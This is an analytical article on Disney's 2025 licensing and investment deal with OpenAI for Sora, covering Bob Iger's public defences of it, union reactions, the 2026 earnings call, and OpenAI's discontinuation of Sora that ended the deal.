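Disney would also invest $1 billion in OpenAI and receive warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later. Ghaffary and Buckley report in *OpenAI deal to license Disney characters is entirely in stock* that OpenAI was worth $500 billion at the time, so $1 billion would have bought about 0.2% of it. Disney agreed to become a "major customer" of OpenAI, building products and tools on its models and giving ChatGPT to Disney employees.

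Iger said on the day of the announcement that the licence would be exclusive for part of its term, though the announcement itself did not mention exclusivity. Particle.news' *Disney Sets One-Year Exclusive in OpenAI Deal* gives the period as one year, after which Disney could make similar deals with other AI companies. The deal was not yet final because the two companies still had to negotiate "definitive agreements" and get their boards' approval.

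### Iger and Altman on CNBC

Iger defended the deal that day on CNBC alongside Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The two had met in 2022, while Iger was retired, and Altman had given him a "bit of a road map" of OpenAI's plans. Iger said Altman's predictions had come true much faster than either man expected (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Creativity is the new productivity*).

In *Bob Iger says Disney’s $1 billion deal with OpenAI is an ‘opportunity’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) quotes Iger as saying, "We've always viewed technological advances as opportunity, not threat." "Always" is an exaggeration, since Iger told investors in May 2023 that AI would be "highly disruptive", and Disney sent Google a letter the week of the OpenAI deal accusing it of copyright infringement on a "massive scale". Iger told CNBC that talks with Google "didn't bear fruit" and that Disney "felt we had no choice".

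He also said that AI's growth was "going to happen regardless", and that Disney would rather take part than watch. He had made the same argument from inevitability at Canva Create, but it works better here, because a company that expects people to make videos of its characters anyway has a good reason to sell a licence. But inevitability doesn't give Disney a reason to buy shares in the licensee or promise it a period of exclusivity. Iger justified the shares separately, calling the investment "a way in, of sorts" that would help Disney understand a technology that mattered to its long-term business, according to TheWrap's *Bob Iger Insists $1 Billion OpenAI Deal Is Not a Threat*.

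Iger compared the deal to Disney's 2005 decision to license its shows to Apple's iTunes store. In both cases, Disney moved early to sell through a new service that it could have treated as a threat. However, iTunes sold finished episodes, while Sora would make new scenes that nobody at Disney had written, drawn or approved.

Iger said OpenAI was putting "guardrails" around the use of the characters, which would make Sora "a safe environment" for consumers. OpenAI promised age-appropriate policies and controls against illegal or harmful material, but the announcement didn't specify what users could not make the characters do.

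Iger's assurance that there was "nothing for us to be concerned about" was too strong for a licensed service that hadn't started, and Sora's first months gave some reason for doubt. In October, OpenAI had paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his daughter, Bernice King, complained that people were using his image in a demeaning way, but users had already made and shared the videos. The Information doubted that guardrails would prevent offensive videos of Disney characters.

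### Were the creators safe?

Iger said the licence "does not in any way represent a threat to the creators at all" because it left out likenesses and voices. He said the deal "honors them and respects them", partly because OpenAI would pay for the licence.

The licence's exclusions protected performers by barring Sora from generating Han Solo with Harrison Ford's face or Woody with Tom Hanks's voice. This protection was a key demand of the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, which had met both companies about the terms, according to TheWrap's *Unions Raise Flag on Disney-OpenAI Deal’s Infringement Concerns*.

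But the exclusions didn't protect animators or writers. Disney can separate an actor's face or voice from a character, but not an animator's work on Simba, because the way Simba looks and moves is what Disney was licensing. Writers are in much the same position, since they gave the characters their personalities and histories.

In an open letter that Cartoon Brew published in full, the Animation Guild, the union of Hollywood's animation workers, said its members had created many of Disney's most famous characters but had "never received compensation for the licensing of these characters" and would not benefit from the new videos. It asked whether Disney would pay the artists, writers and technicians behind the characters, or the users who made hit videos. Iger had told CNBC that "almost everybody can be a creator of sorts", as quoted in Kennedy's *Disney CEO Bob Iger*, but he hadn't offered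 to pay the new creators either.

The licence fee was to go to Disney. Five days after the announcement, Ghaffary and Buckley reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI would pay for the characters entirely in warrants, with no cash. Both companies declined to comment. If the report is right, Disney was giving up immediate income in the hope that OpenAI's shares would rise, and the licence would have brought in no cash that Disney could have shared with artists.

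A better version of Iger's argument is that an AI company that pays for characters accepts that it needs permission, which helps protect the films and series that pay creators' wages. Iger came close to saying this when he said OpenAI was "respecting and valuing our creativity", including that of the people who had created the characters, as quoted in Fox Business' *Disney CEO defends massive AI deal, says creators won't be threatened*. But animators benefit from this only if Disney keeps hiring them.

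The writers' union drew the opposite conclusion from the deal. In a letter to members, *WGA on Disney-Sora Licensing Deal* (Writers Guild of America, East, 2025), its leaders said that OpenAI and other companies had trained their systems on stolen work, and that Disney's deal with OpenAI "appears to sanction its theft of our work". They supported Disney's letter to Google, and planned to question Disney about the licence at the annual AI meeting required by the 2023 contract. Disney's announcement didn't settle their complaint, because it described what Sora would be able to generate but not what OpenAI had trained it on.

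SAG-AFTRA responded much more calmly than the writers and animators, probably because the exclusions protected its members and not theirs. In a statement reprinted in Gizmodo's *Hollywood’s Labor Unions Respond to Disney’s Dystopian New AI Deal*, the union promised to "closely monitor" the deal and acknowledged that Disney and OpenAI had each assured it that they would meet their obligations to performers. By January it thought the deal could be good for transparency, according to Gizmodo's *SAG-AFTRA Is Keeping an Eye on the Disney/OpenAI Deal*. Equity, the British performers' union, wanted performers' rights to be central to any future licence, according to BroadwayWorld's *Equity Responds To Disney’s $1B OpenAI Deal, Calling For Stronger AI Protections* (2025).

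Iger also offered the reassurance that the videos would last only 30 seconds, so "we're not talking about creating shorts or movies". That is a fair point about the licence, since Disney was unlikely to cancel a film because fans could make short clips. The greater risk to jobs probably came from Disney's other promise, to build tools on OpenAI's models. Disney did not say whether its animators or writers would use those tools, or how many of them it would then need.

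### The call of 2 February 2026

Iger raised AI in his opening remarks on the February 2026 earnings call, according to the official transcript, Disney's *Q1 FY26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). Disney planned to put "a curated slate of Sora-generated content" on Disney+ as part of a move into short and vertical video. In May 2023 and November 2025, he had mentioned AI only when answering analysts' questions.

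David Karnovsky of JPMorgan, who had asked about licensing in November, wanted to know how Disney would select the videos and whether a flood of AI material would affect demand for Disney's new programmes and archive.

Iger explained that people would be able to prompt Sora for 30-second videos of "about 250 of our characters that do not include a human voice or face". He called the deal "a three-year agreement that we are getting paid for". He said he had noticed the "huge growth" of short and user-generated video on services such as YouTube, and that the deal would give Disney+ a quick start. He hoped to later let subscribers make videos with Sora inside Disney+, the feature he had announced in November. He told another analyst, John Hodulik of UBS, that he imagined the videos would arrive "sometime in fiscal 2026", which for Disney ends around the start of October. Disney was keeping the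 30-second limit for now.

Curation would have partly addressed the worry that crude or dull videos might hurt the characters' reputation, because Disney+ viewers would see only clips that Disney had picked. On Sora itself, users could still share whatever got past OpenAI's controls. Karnovsky had asked how the selection would work, but Iger didn't say who would choose the clips or by what standard.

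Asked about the effect on other programming, Iger said, "I don't really see that it will have any impact at all." He gave no reason, and the answer is hard to reconcile with his other remarks on the call. He expected the clips to "greatly enhance engagement", and he had just told investors that "Zootopia 2" was lifting viewership of related titles on Disney+. A popular clip might also lead viewers to older titles, or it might take up time that a child would have spent on a series. Perhaps the clips would mostly have taken time from YouTube, leaving viewing of Disney's own programmes about the same. But Disney had no viewing figures to go on, since it hadn't shown any of the clips.

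Iger then listed three uses of AI:

- creativity, as "a tool to help the creative process"
- productivity, "which is simply being more efficient"
- "connectivity", his word for a closer relationship with the consumer

In May 2023 Iger had named only efficiency and getting closer to the customer. The Sora licence was almost entirely about connectivity. Creativity was new and mattered most to animators and writers, but he gave no example. It also overlaps with productivity, since a tool that helps an animator finish a scene in half the time serves both. Nobody on the call asked what Disney would do with the time saved.

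Within days, Disney named Josh D'Amaro, the head of its theme parks, as Iger's successor. BlogMickey's *First Interview Since CEO News* (2026) transcribed the two men's joint interview with David Muir of ABC. Muir asked how Disney could adopt AI while protecting its IP and the people who create it. Iger replied that Disney had chosen D'Amaro partly because he "views technology as an opportunity and not a threat". He repeated that no generation had ever been able to stand in the way of technological advance, but did not address how Disney would protect its IP or the people who create it.

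### Why Sora closed

Iger handed over to D'Amaro on 18 March. On the evening of Monday 23 March, staff from Disney and OpenAI met to work on a project linked to Sora. Thirty minutes after the meeting, Disney's team learned that OpenAI was dropping the tool. A person familiar with the matter called it "a big rug-pull", according to a Reuters report that BusinessWorld ran as *OpenAI drops AI video tool Sora, startling Disney*. OpenAI announced the decision the next day. Cartoon Brew noted that OpenAI had published a guide to using Sora safely only a day before the announcement.

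Altman later said he had warned both Iger and D'Amaro before the decision, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*. Both accounts could be true if the two executives told no one else.

OpenAI's main reason for discontinuing Sora was a shortage of computing power. Sora used a great deal of it, and OpenAI wanted its chips and staff for business products as competition from Anthropic and Google grew, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). "It's always about compute," Altman said. He believed the next generation of models, and the agents they could power, were important enough to justify stopping other projects.

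OpenAI also had less reason to keep Sora. The app had reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but by January its downloads had fallen 45%, Axios reported. OpenAI considered moving Sora into ChatGPT but decided against it. Altman said such a feature could encourage addictive use, according to Business Today (2026). He did not blame Disney, the unions or copyright.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed it was winding down the partnership. Unnamed sources told Axios and Reuters that no money had changed hands, and Reuters' sources added that the transaction had never closed. Disney's characters never reached Sora, according to TheATDB's (2026) summary of a Variety story. Disney+ therefore had no licensed videos to show. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* states that the app closed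 on 26 April and that the version other companies' software could use was scheduled to close on 24 September.

When Iger told investors in February that Disney was "getting paid", the company had received no money and the deal was unfinished. He may only have been describing the terms, but an investor could easily have thought the income had started.

When the deal collapsed, Disney lost only a few months' work and a feature it had promised to subscribers. It kept its $1 billion and control of its characters. Iger's premise that AI video would grow "regardless" still held, because rivals such as Google and Runway offered similar tools. His conclusion that Disney should join that growth held up less well, because Disney had to pick a particular company to work with, and that company decided its chips were better used elsewhere. Disney also never got to test his assurances about guardrails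 or the effect on other programmes.

### Iger after Disney, and his successor

In April 2026 Iger became an adviser to Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. He had worked there briefly in 2022 and first met Altman then, according to TheWrap's *Bob Iger Returns to Venture Firm Thrive After Disney Departure*. He already owned a stake in Thrive, according to *Bob Iger rejoins Thrive Capital as advisor after Disney exit*. If he held that stake in December, he may have had an indirect financial interest in OpenAI when he agreed to Disney's investment in the company, much as he had one in Canva when he praised AI design tools. Disney did not mention this in its announcement.

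Iger has spoken about AI at least twice since leaving. The Financial Times told him that people can now use AI to remake Mickey Mouse hundreds of times because the copyright on "Steamboat Willie", Mickey's 1928 debut, has expired. "I think that the artist is always going to have it over AI," he replied, as quoted by Ace in *Bob Iger Talks About the Deals He Almost Made, AI, and More*. He said a good story, well told, would find its audience. This was a more generous view of artists than the one he usually gave investors, but he was predicting how audiences would respond, not what would happen to artists' jobs.

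On 19 June, Iger talked to CNBC at Shanghai Disneyland, in an interview published as *Former Disney CEO Bob Iger On What China Has Meant* (2026). He thought AI "in the hands of a creator" could produce more compelling entertainment, perhaps more efficiently. When the interviewer, Eunice Yoon, pressed him on the risks, he talked about Walt Disney's courage through the Depression and the Second World War, and warned against being "risk averse". He didn't name any risks of AI or mention the loss of control over IP that had worried him in 2023.

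D'Amaro has taken much the same approach. In the joint interview he said that human creativity "never gets replaced" and that AI had "supercharged" Disney's creative staff, who were already using it in their studios. After Sora closed, Disney said it would "continue to engage with AI platforms" while respecting IP and "the rights of creators". It kept talking to OpenAI about other ways to work together and continued its lawsuit against Midjourney.
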